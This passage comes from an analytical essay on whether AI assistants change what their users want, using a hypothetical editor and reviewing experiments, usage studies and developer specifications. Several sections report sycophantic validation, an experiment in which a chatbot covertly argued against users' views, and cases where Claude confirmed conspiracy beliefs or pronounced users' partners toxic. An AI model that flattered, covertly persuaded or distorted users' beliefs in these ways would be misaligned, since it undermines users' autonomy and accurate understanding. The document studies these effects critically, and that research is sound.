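| Enoch | Passes unless somebody wronged her | Fails if the praise involved a wrong, such as deception | Passes |
| Koralus | Fails if a question about her evenings would change her mind | Passes if the praise has supplied her answers | Passes while her reasons hold up |

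Most verdicts on versions A and B depend on facts that someone would have to investigate, and the editor may not be a good source. The philosopher John Doris accepts the psychological finding that people are routinely mistaken about the origins of their own behaviour. This nearly rules out historical tests for most preferences, because there is no record of earlier influences such as the editor's childhood. But an assistant can keep a complete record of its year with her, including every remark it made and who first suggested each meeting, so historical tests are easier to apply to AI than to almost any other influence on a person.

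To apply Christman's tests, she would need to write down in January what she cares about in her work, and later read an account of the year that includes the running totals. Her reaction may depend on how the account is worded, since "You filled your diary" and "the assistant filled every hour it saved you" are both true. Two people could write separate accounts, and if she reacts differently to each, her reaction is weak evidence. Mele's test needs the same trial of free evenings and practice that would help distinguish learning from adaptation. Enoch's test needs the company's files on what it trained the assistant to encourage, what it knew about the effects and what it told customers. A court or regulator could obtain those files, but she probably couldn't.

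An interviewer would also have to find out whether the editor's preference has changed or she is only choosing among the options she has. Enoch points out that a teenager who can't become a composer and chooses philosophy over law may not have changed her preferences. She has adapted only if she now ranks philosophy above composing. Likewise, when the editor says she would rather leave the page to the assistant, she may mean only that she prefers this given her current schedule. The interviewer should ask whether she would still prefer it if she had the time and could do the work well herself.

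Even a complete log shows only that the praise came before the change. To find out whether the praise caused it, one could compare editors who use the assistant with editors who use an otherwise identical one that doesn't praise delegation. Suppose that 30 in 100 give up the front page without the praise and 50 in 100 do with it. If the praise never led anyone to keep the page, it changed the decision of 20 of those 50, but the figures can't show which 20. This matters for Enoch's test because he allows that a preference may still be autonomous if some other cause would have been enough to produce it. So the test could give only a probable verdict on any one editor's preference.

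A full record of how the editor's mind changed would also be dangerous to her if someone such as her employer obtained it. Koralus wants privacy strong enough to protect freedom of thought, which he considers a stricter standard than freedom of expression requires. The log should therefore belong to the editor, and she should decide who reads it. But if she is content, she has no reason to show it to anyone. In January, before the assistant has had any influence on her, she could ask her deputy to go through the log with her at the end of the year.

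## Controlled experiments on how preferences shift

A log can't show what the editor would have wanted without the assistant, but experiments that randomly assign who receives an influence can estimate how it changes what groups of people want. Psychologists have long used such experiments to study whether people devalue what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In 2026, several teams ran similar experiments with people who talk to AI.

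### Whether people devalue what they can't have

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people before the US presidential election of 2000. They gave people different impressions of how likely each candidate was to win, then asked how desirable each victory would be. Democrats and Republicans thought better of a candidate who seemed likely to win, even one they opposed, and less of their own candidate if he seemed likely to lose. The effect appeared only in people who cared about the result, which fits Elster's view of sour grapes as an escape from frustration. If people had instead taken a candidate's good chances as a sign that many voters saw merit in him, those with no party should have adjusted their ratings too, and they didn't.

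In *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (2020), Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent gave people made-up results on a practice test. Those told they had done badly predicted less happiness from a future top score than those told they had done well. But when people did get a top score, both groups were about equally happy. Those who had failed at first seem to have kept wanting success while believing that it wouldn't mean much to them. If the editor in version A has changed in this way, she could sincerely say that choosing a front page would give her no pleasure, and be wrong. Having her spend an evening at the layout desk would test this better than interviewing her. These effects followed brief feedback on a test, though, and a desire that she hasn't acted on for a year may really be gone.

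Another common experiment tests whether choosing changes what people want. People rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's falls, which psychologists took as evidence that people talk themselves into liking what they chose. *How choice affects and reflects preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the same result can appear when nobody's preferences have changed.

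Suppose Ann's true liking is 7 out of 10 for one poster and 5 for another, but each rating she gives is a point too high or too low. She happens to rate both 6 at first. Offered one to take home, she picks the poster she really prefers. When many people like Ann rate the posters again, their errors cancel out and the averages come to 7 and 5. The gap has grown from zero to two points because the choice revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed. Chen and Risen also had some people rate the items twice before choosing. The gap between the items they later chose and rejected still grew from the first rating to the second, which the choice could not have caused because they hadn't made it yet.

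This means that researchers who study people after they have sorted themselves into groups may mistake an existing preference for a change, though it doesn't prove that choices never change preferences. Suppose a company surveys customers who handed a task to its assistant, and they report liking the task less than they did in an earlier survey. They may have handed it over because they already liked it less than the earlier survey recorded.

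### Five minutes of support from a person or an AI

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, avoided this problem by asking people which conversation partner they wanted and then assigning them one at random. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month, said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant, and then exchanged text messages for five minutes with the partner they were assigned. They knew whether they were talking to a chatbot or a stranger, and both were instructed to be supportive. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The research involved 1,951 people, but some only answered a survey and others served as listeners, so the results on later preferences come from 944.

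Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI the next time they had a significant emotional experience, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues emphasise the pull towards AI, but the number of people in each group who had chosen AI beforehand suggests a different emphasis.

| Conversation partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI after | Change in percentage points |
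|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Another person | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |

On these figures, most of the difference arose because talking to a person made people more inclined to do so again. The comparison is rough because the wording changed between the two questions. The first offered "another participant" for a conversation that was about to happen, while the second offered a "human stranger" at some point in the future. If the new wording made the human option less appealing, talking to the AI shifted preferences less than the table suggests, and talking to a person shifted them more. A group that had no conversation would have shown how much the wording mattered. The change in wording doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, since both answered the same questions.

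Much of this looks like ordinary learning. Before the conversation, people expected a human listener to be more judgemental than an AI. After talking to a human, they rated human listeners 1.23 points less judgemental on a seven-point scale. Those who talked to an AI raised their rating of its emotional support by 1.07 points. People who find a listener less judgemental or more supportive than they expected have a good reason to choose that kind of listener again.

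In Shi and colleagues' study, the 171 people who asked for a human partner and got an AI were the most like the fox. They were more likely to choose AI next time than people who had asked for a human and got one. They may have adapted by making the best of what they had, but both options were open again when they answered, and Elster expects adaptive preferences to reverse once the lost option returns. Their opinion of the AI's emotional support had also risen to the level that people who chose AI had held from the start. Sour grapes would involve thinking less of the human partner they were denied, but Shi and colleagues asked people to describe only the partner they had, so these ratings can't show whether that happened.

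Having a choice also affected how people rated the conversation. Only those who had asked for AI support rated it higher than human support. An automated analysis found the AI's messages equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for it, so the difference came from how people received them. Satisfaction scores from people who chose an assistant may therefore overstate how satisfied others would be if their employer installed it.

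The researchers recorded beliefs as well as choices, so their design comes close to an informed-desire test. They could tell people how often each kind of partner turns out to be judgemental or unhelpful, then ask again whom they would choose. If people kept their preference after learning this, it would be harder to attribute to one lucky or unlucky conversation.

### A month of daily conversations

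Five minutes is short, and people answered straight afterwards, so Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study with OpenAI. The 981 people in the final sample talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or whatever they liked. At the start and the end, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could name both AI and people, so each row's percentages can total more than 100.

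| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, start to end | Chose a human, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% to 31.9% | 82.1% to 76.5% |

Overall, about 64 more people chose AI at the end than at the start, and about 55 fewer chose a human. Even in the group with personal topics, far more people still wanted to talk to a human than to an AI.

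The non-personal group barely changed, so spending time with a chatbot was not enough to produce the shift. Learning would explain this well, since someone who discusses recipes with ChatGPT for a month finds out little about how it responds to her worries. The result also fits growing attachment, because people who confide in something may become fond of it whether or not it helps them. To distinguish the two, researchers could take the AI away for a few months and then ask again. By Elster's reasoning, returning to the old situation should not by itself erase what a person has learned.

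Some features of the study make the size of the shift uncertain. It had no group that went without AI, so the non-personal group has to serve as the comparison. The groups also differed at the start, before the conversations could have had any effect. Nearly a third of the personal group chose AI then, compared with a fifth of the non-personal group, a larger gap than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. Dropout may have contributed to this gap, because more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled are missing from the final sample. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot would have had good reason to leave the personal group. The differences between groups remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but such an adjustment can't fully correct for people leaving because of what the study asked them to do.

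The messages suggest a possible cause. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI at the end. Each increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) in the rate of validation was associated with roughly double the odds. However, validation was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the preference. Someone who enjoys confiding in a chatbot will tell it more about her feelings and so receive more validation.

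The study's records would suit Christman's tests. With more than 300,000 messages, the researchers could have shown each participant how often ChatGPT had validated her feelings, along with examples, and asked whether she minded. She would do well on the tests if she said that this was why she liked ChatGPT, but not if she felt that it had manipulated her.

For accounts of autonomy such as Oshana's, which require real options, what people did next matters more. The study recorded whom they said they would choose, but not whom they turned to. If they stopped calling friends, those friends might eventually become unavailable, and a mild preference for AI could become hard to reverse.

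### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied validation, one part of sycophancy, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no AI. The sycophantic version supported the user's view, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version raised counterarguments. People in the AI groups had twelve conversations over three weeks about situations in their own lives. The researchers chose topics where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

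Each week, people rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. The difference between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to ask the AI as to ask the people closest to them. The effect was small, at 0.19 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic AI would lean further towards AI about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if sycophancy made no difference.

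The result is a difference between groups rather than a measured change in each person, because the first survey asked about AI chatbots in general and the weekly ones asked about the person's own chatbot, so the answers aren't directly comparable. The effect appeared early and lasted for the three weeks, so the study gives little reason to think it would keep growing. People without an AI completed surveys only at the beginning and end, so the weekly figures show the effect of talking to an agreeable AI instead of a neutral one, not the effect of having an AI adviser at all.

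People with the sycophantic AI also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 points out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people, and there was no clear difference in how well they felt other people understood them. But people in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. A statistical analysis linked this smaller gap to the lower satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that the AI might have turned people against their friends by taking their side in quarrels. They tested this with another 1,099 people and found no increase in blame after a single conversation.

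If this interpretation is right, the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Their lower satisfaction doesn't by itself show that they lost autonomy. The village women whom Nussbaum met also became less content when they learned that life could be better, and their discontent was an improvement. A person who has never had a good listener might learn from an AI how it feels to be heard, and reasonably expect more of her husband. But an AI that supports whatever she says sets a standard that an honest friend can't meet. Whether the new standard is her own may depend on whether she would keep it if she knew where it came from.

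Whether the shift in advice-seeking was ordinary learning depends on the same question. Feeling understood by the AI accounted statistically for 59 percent of the shift, and finding it helpful for 48 percent. The two explanations overlap, and neither feeling was randomly varied. Feeling understood is normally good evidence about an adviser, but this AI would have supported a participant whatever she decided, so its agreement gave her no information about her decision. She learned something false if she took agreement for understanding, but she made no mistake if she knew the AI was flattering her and enjoyed it anyway.

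The participants didn't know which kind of AI they had. To apply Colburn's covertness test, the researchers would only have to tell people in the sycophantic group, "We instructed this chatbot to support your views," and ask again where they would go for advice. If the preference then disappeared, the influence had depended on their not knowing about it.

One conversation can change what people expect of others. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic AI expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand it would take more effort. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough. Both effects were small, but they suggest how a person might gradually talk to friends less without ever deciding that she prefers an AI, because each time, talking to them seems unnecessary.

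### How much agreement people want

In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, unlabeled and in random order, and then asked which one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

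This is a kind of endorsement, and it came after people had tried the alternatives, but it is weak because each conversation lasted only three turns. Nobody in the study had used the AI they picked for three weeks, or learned that it might make time with friends less satisfying. An informed-desire test would tell them those results before they chose. Their reasons for choosing also matter. A person who wants comfort after a bad day may be right to choose the AI that makes her feel understood, but that is a poor reason to choose it for advice on whether to leave her job.

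Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people's desire for agreement has limits. About 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to give to a stranger or how to invest a sum. Before each decision, they said which option they leaned toward. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, to one with extra instructions to make them feel confident in that leaning, or to none. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot and said whether they would like the same one again. For a small random share, that answer determined which chatbot they got later, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

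People liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the evidence for this difference is weak. These effects are tiny and mainly rule out strong demand for more flattery.

The two results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. In the choice study, a second round of processing removed affirming language from the neutral AI's responses. The ordinary chatbot in the decision study was already sycophantic, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported what the person was inclined to do. People may want about as much agreement as current products give them. Conlon and Schwardmann say their result doesn't mean people dislike sycophancy, and suggest that companies may already have matched it to users'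 tastes. They also tested 54 other models and found no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024. The two studies also covered different subjects, and people may want more comfort when discussing a divorce than when choosing an investment.

The decision study also found that talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced the difference in choices between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because the chatbot also mentioned considerations they had overlooked. Where a task had a correct answer, people's answers became more accurate, so at least part of the change was learning. The more sycophantic chatbot left the difference about where it would have been with no conversation. Neither result matches the prediction of 82 percent of the 249 researchers surveyed, who expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Intuition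 therefore seems an unreliable guide to how an agreeable assistant affects its user, which should lower confidence in any verdict on the editor that assumes she must have taken in the assistant's praise.

People made these choices within minutes, about small sums and hypothetical policies, so their first leanings were hardly settled preferences. After each decision, they said how certain they were that they had chosen what was best for them. The more sycophantic chatbot raised that certainty more than the ordinary one, but appeared to improve accuracy less. This still matters for endorsement tests, because an overseer's confidence that she has made the right decision for herself may partly reflect how much her assistant has encouraged her.

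### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The experiment closest to the constant praise in version B is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

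Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the covert effect kept adding up at the same rate for a year, it would reach about 0.22 standard deviations, well below the effect of the open conversation. The result doesn't show that it would keep adding up, and people might just as easily get used to the arguments and ignore them.

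This is reassuring about slow, hidden influence, and it counts against assuming that small nudges must add up as they did in the simulations by Mitelut and colleagues.

This experiment is weaker evidence about wants. It measured opinions on a policy, and a person can change her mind about a tax without wanting anything different from her own life. The influence also differed from the assistant's influence on the editor in ways that probably matter. The chatbot argued against what people already thought, while the assistant in version B praises the editor for something she has just done, and people may resist arguments more than compliments. An economic policy may also seldom come up in everyday conversations with a chatbot, whereas the editor has to decide every day who will choose the front page.

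Someone who changes her mind after an openly persuasive conversation can usually say why, so her new opinion has a good chance of passing Colburn's test and, if the arguments were accurate, of being ordinary learning. In this experiment, open persuasion produced the larger change, although it worries defenders of autonomy less. But a chatbot can still mislead someone who knows it is trying to persuade her. To find out whether this happened, researchers would have to check the chatbot's claims and see whether people kept their new opinions after hearing the other side.

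Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracy. This point applies less to an overseer at work, such as the editor, who can't easily avoid an assistant that keeps her calendar. She may well ask it whether she should keep choosing the front page, and any openly persuasive answer would then come at her own request.

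### Taking a task away

All of these AI experiments changed whom people talked to or what they heard. None of them had an AI take over a task that people loved, as the assistant did in version A. The psychological studies of sour grapes are closer to her situation, but they deal with election results and test scores, and the people in them hadn't lost something they used to do.

A suitable experiment would recruit people who enjoy one part of their work and randomly assign some of them to hand it to an assistant for six months. Random assignment is necessary for the reason Chen and Risen gave, since people who volunteer to hand over a task may already like it less than they say. Some of those who hand it over would still practice it weekly. If only the people who didn't practice lost interest, that would suggest that declining skill or lack of time was responsible. If both groups lost interest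 equally, something else about handing over the task would be the more likely cause.

At the end, everyone would get the task back, with enough free time and training to do it well. People whose interest returned would have lost it only while the task was out of reach, as Elster expects of an adaptive preference. If other people's interest stayed low, the researchers would need to find out whether they had found something better to do or had forgotten what they used to enjoy. The researchers could explain to half of this group how their interest had probably faded and see whether any of them changed their minds.

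Deliberately letting people's skills decline for half a year is hard to justify, and few employers would agree to it. But many newsrooms and offices introduce AI assistants one department at a time. If they randomized the order and asked staff beforehand which tasks they cared about, they could run most of this experiment without causing any losses beyond those of the planned rollout.

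## What is observed in everyday use of AI assistants

A staggered rollout would cover only a few tasks in one office. Records of ordinary use cover far more people, but nobody assigned those people to use AI in a particular way, so the records are better for describing what happens than for explaining it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could distort what a person believes, values or does. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic.

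### Judgements that conflict with a person's own values

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions conflict with her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest, which is home to endangered species, is only degraded scrubland. Her value judgement would be inauthentic if she knew the facts and cared about the forest, but gave way to pressure she didn't notice and concluded that economic needs should come first. Her actions would conflict with her values if she was short of time and asked the AI to write her public comment, and the comment misstated her position.

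The researchers define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. They think each person has to discover these for herself, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for hers risks disempowering her even if it means well.

The test of autonomy closest to this definition is Enoch's non-alienation, which requires that a person's own deep commitments determine how things go. The definition doesn't depend on whether a person endorses her judgement at the time, since the woman in the forest example may be quite satisfied with her new view. But it works only if her deeper values stay the same. If a year of praise for delegation changed what the newspaper editor values most deeply, her new judgements would match her new values, and nothing would be wrong by this definition. Carey and Everitt's conditions have the same gap.

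Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment either, unless the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In Version A of the editor example, whether the lost skill counts depends on what the editor valued. If she valued choosing the page herself, she has lost a skill she needed to act on that value. But if she valued a good newspaper, losing her layout skills may be no more disempowering than losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

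### How the researchers rated conversations

A transcript rarely shows what someone's deeper values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare the situation to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes her understanding of her illness. That position creates a potential for harm whether or not the doctor misuses it.

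| Potential for | What it involves | A severe case | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could lead the user to false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | Agreeing emphatically with what the user already suspects |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Verdicts on other people's character |
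| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | Complete scripts, ready to send |

One version of Claude discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three scales. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

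More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" from the model and a "severe" from the human count as agreement. The first step also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues accept that their figures are rough.

### Rare cases, mostly in personal matters

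Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe kinds, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Each of the other two kinds appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability.

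Moderate or severe potential of some kind was most common in conversations about personal matters. It appeared in around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1 percent in software development, which made up some 40 percent of all use.

Users usually asked for the kind of response they received. In the conversations about values, they asked questions such as "am I wrong", and Claude called their partners toxic or told the users to leave them. Few users pushed back. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to defer and children have to.

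The low rates are reassuring about dramatic cases but are weak evidence about cases like the editor's. In version A, she asks for meetings in her calendar, which would count as a routine task on the scale for actions. In version B, she never asks the assistant to judge how she leads. It volunteers a compliment after a routine instruction, and that would probably be rated mild at most. Because the researchers rated each conversation separately, a thousand such remarks over a year would be rated as a thousand nearly harmless conversations.

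### "It wasn't me"

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential for harm had become real, such as regret or an action based on a false belief, because potential alone doesn't prove harm. Someone who asks Claude whether her sister behaved badly might have reached the same verdict alone, and someone who copies a message from Claude might mean every word of it or never send it. The researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent (roughly 270).

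In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (These phrases are illustrative, because a language model summarised the conversations without quoting them exactly, to protect privacy.) Some of the messages led to arguments or rejection.

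These users had an obedient assistant, which wrote the message they asked for, and they sent it. But their situation is nearly the reverse of the editor's, because they could disown the message only if they still held values that conflicted with it. An overseer whose values had shifted along with her actions would feel no conflict and no regret. The users' reaction resembles the alienation in Christman's later test, though without the lengthy reflection he requires.

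The distorted beliefs fit this explanation. People had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most still held their beliefs and expressed no regret. The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements in the December conversations, but they warn against reading much into this because their method could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation.

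### A rise over time, and above-average approval

Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked further back using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025.

The cause is uncertain. Personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it unfolded over several months, and if the models alone had caused it, it should have appeared at once. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

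Better models could even produce such a rise without any change in the worrying conversations themselves. Suppose that of 100 rated conversations, 5 are worrying and 50 are complaints about simple failures. If better models halve the complaints, 75 rated conversations remain, and the same 5 worrying ones rise from 5 percent of the total to 6.7 percent.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations flagged for the potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where there were signs of actual harm, approval was still above average for distorted beliefs but well below average for distorted value judgements and actions, of which this sample contained a few cases. This is probably because the researchers often identified the last two by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation don't rate it well.

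A thumbs up applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. They may have liked the warmth and not noticed the verdicts. The experiments on sycophancy found that people's desire for agreement has limits. Still, a company that trained its assistant on these ratings alone would reward the kind of conversation it should worry about.

Companies often train AI assistants using a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the rest, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

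### What users say about themselves

Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 21.9 percent of them raised a concern about autonomy or agency, compared with 22.3 percent who worried about jobs and 26.7 percent who worried about unreliable answers. The autonomy category includes people becoming passive, AI making decisions without oversight, and employers forcing staff to use AI, so the figure doesn't show how many people fear that AI will change what they want.

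Some remarks are closer to the editor's situation. One person, describing the boundary between their own work and Claude's, said "it feels like Claude is drawing the line". A lawyer in Israel who saves time by having AI review contracts feared losing the ability to read them without it. A user in South Korea confided in Claude while a friendship was under strain, lost the friend, and called it a stupid choice.

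Others wanted to hand things over for their own reasons. A manager in Denmark hoped that AI would take on the mental load of daily life and give back "undivided attention", which resembles version C.

People who benefited from AI often worried about it too. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that people who had found emotional support in AI were three times more likely to fear becoming dependent on it. The support may have made them more dependent, or perhaps only people who have received such support can imagine missing it. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, and they included only people who still used Claude and were willing to talk to it about itself.

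Some people object to AI influence without being asked about it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, reanalysed a survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI should behave. About 18 percent opposed AI that tries to influence its users, but this category also included bias, so some of these people may only have wanted balanced answers. The answers averaged 40 words and recorded what came to mind first, so the other 82 percent didn't necessarily welcome influence, and many may not have thought of it. Forty-nine percent of respondents asked for truthfulness, but truthful remarks can still change what someone wants.

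### Whether the work feels like one's own

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people in August 2026 to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't. Only 64 people described at least one task, and most respondents were heavy users whom the researchers reached through their networks and social media, so the study is more useful for ideas than for reliable percentages.

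People felt that work was theirs when they had led, revised or rewritten it, but not when they had only approved what the AI produced. One respondent had reviewed everything and still said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." An obedient assistant guarantees only that its user is in the loop. The editor can inspect and overrule every page, but by the end of the year she only approves them.

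Lacking the skill to do a task alone often didn't stop people from feeling that the work was theirs. When a task felt like theirs, only 42 percent were sure they could have done it without AI, compared with 63 percent when it didn't. Two people who had always wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw felt strongly that the results were their own, because the vision was theirs. But people disowned work they couldn't understand or evaluate, such as code they couldn't fix.

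*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a larger gap in how much ownership students claimed over their code. Those who used AI claimed 45 percent, against 81 percent for those who didn't. The students who used AI finished faster and did better at first, but remembered less.

Owning a piece of work is different from owning a preference. The editor could feel that the page is no longer hers and still have freely chosen to give it up, as in version C. But the two may be connected. Several of Wei and colleagues' respondents found out what they wanted by rejecting a bad draft, and one said that disagreeing with the AI became part of their own thinking. If so, an assistant that rarely produces a bad layout would give the editor few occasions to discover she still has views about layout. Nobody has tested whether people's wants fade in this way.

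### Changes a person doesn't notice

A single interview or survey can record only the changes that a person has noticed or fears. People may worry about a dependence they don't have, or fail to report large changes because they haven't noticed them. The clearest evidence of unnoticed change comes from the people who took up conspiracy theories in conversations with Claude, since most didn't recognise that anything had gone wrong. An outsider could compare their beliefs with the facts, but there is no similar check on whether someone ought to want to choose a front page.

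Self-report can still reveal an unnoticed change if researchers ask the same question twice, as they did in OpenAI's 28-day experiment. Suppose the editor rates her desire to choose the front page at 9 out of 10 in January and 3 in December. The difference shows even if she has forgotten her first answer and doesn't believe she has changed. The two ratings wouldn't show what caused the change, but they would give her deputy or a researcher a reason to ask about it.

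### What developers ask for beyond obedience

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that more capable models must understand people's intentions and values, because instructions don't cover every situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

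*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against two failures. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, is least useful where the user has overlooked something. A model that privately decides what the user "really" wants replaces her judgement with its own. The model should consider how she might respond if given relevant information or time to think. If she is about to send an angry email, it can mention that she might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has made.

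This amounts to an informed-desire test with a safeguard, because the model may use its prediction to choose what to mention but not to overrule her. Earlier that year, OpenAI had explained in *Our approach to the Model Spec* why it was reluctant to go further. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it said, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

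Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), relies more on the model's judgement. It says Claude should not undermine people's ability to stop and correct it, but adds that this "does not mean blind obedience". Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and also give weight to their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. The document accepts reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection, which is an endorsement test. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is similar to Colburn's test for covert influence.

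Either document would help in version A. When a new meeting would run past the page's deadline, the assistant should say so, because the editor has probably overlooked the conflict. Askell and colleagues give a similar example from programming, in which Claude fixes the bug it was asked to fix and points out any others it notices. In version C, both documents would let the assistant hide the drafts as the editor asked.

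Neither offers a test that would settle version B. The editor hears every compliment, so the assistant has no single influence to hide. By December she may well endorse her reliance on it. OpenAI also wants models to use past conversations and memories to understand what people prefer. After a year of praise, those records would show that the editor likes to delegate. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

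The vagueness is partly deliberate. Askell and colleagues prefer judgement to rules because rules fail in unforeseen situations, but they concede that rules make violations easier to identify. Easy identification matters here because a company may profit from its users' reliance. Yuval Shany objects that the constitution avoids some hard questions, including possible conflicts between Claude's loyalty to Anthropic and its commitment to an environment in which people can trust information (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI).

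Both documents also describe intended behavior. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

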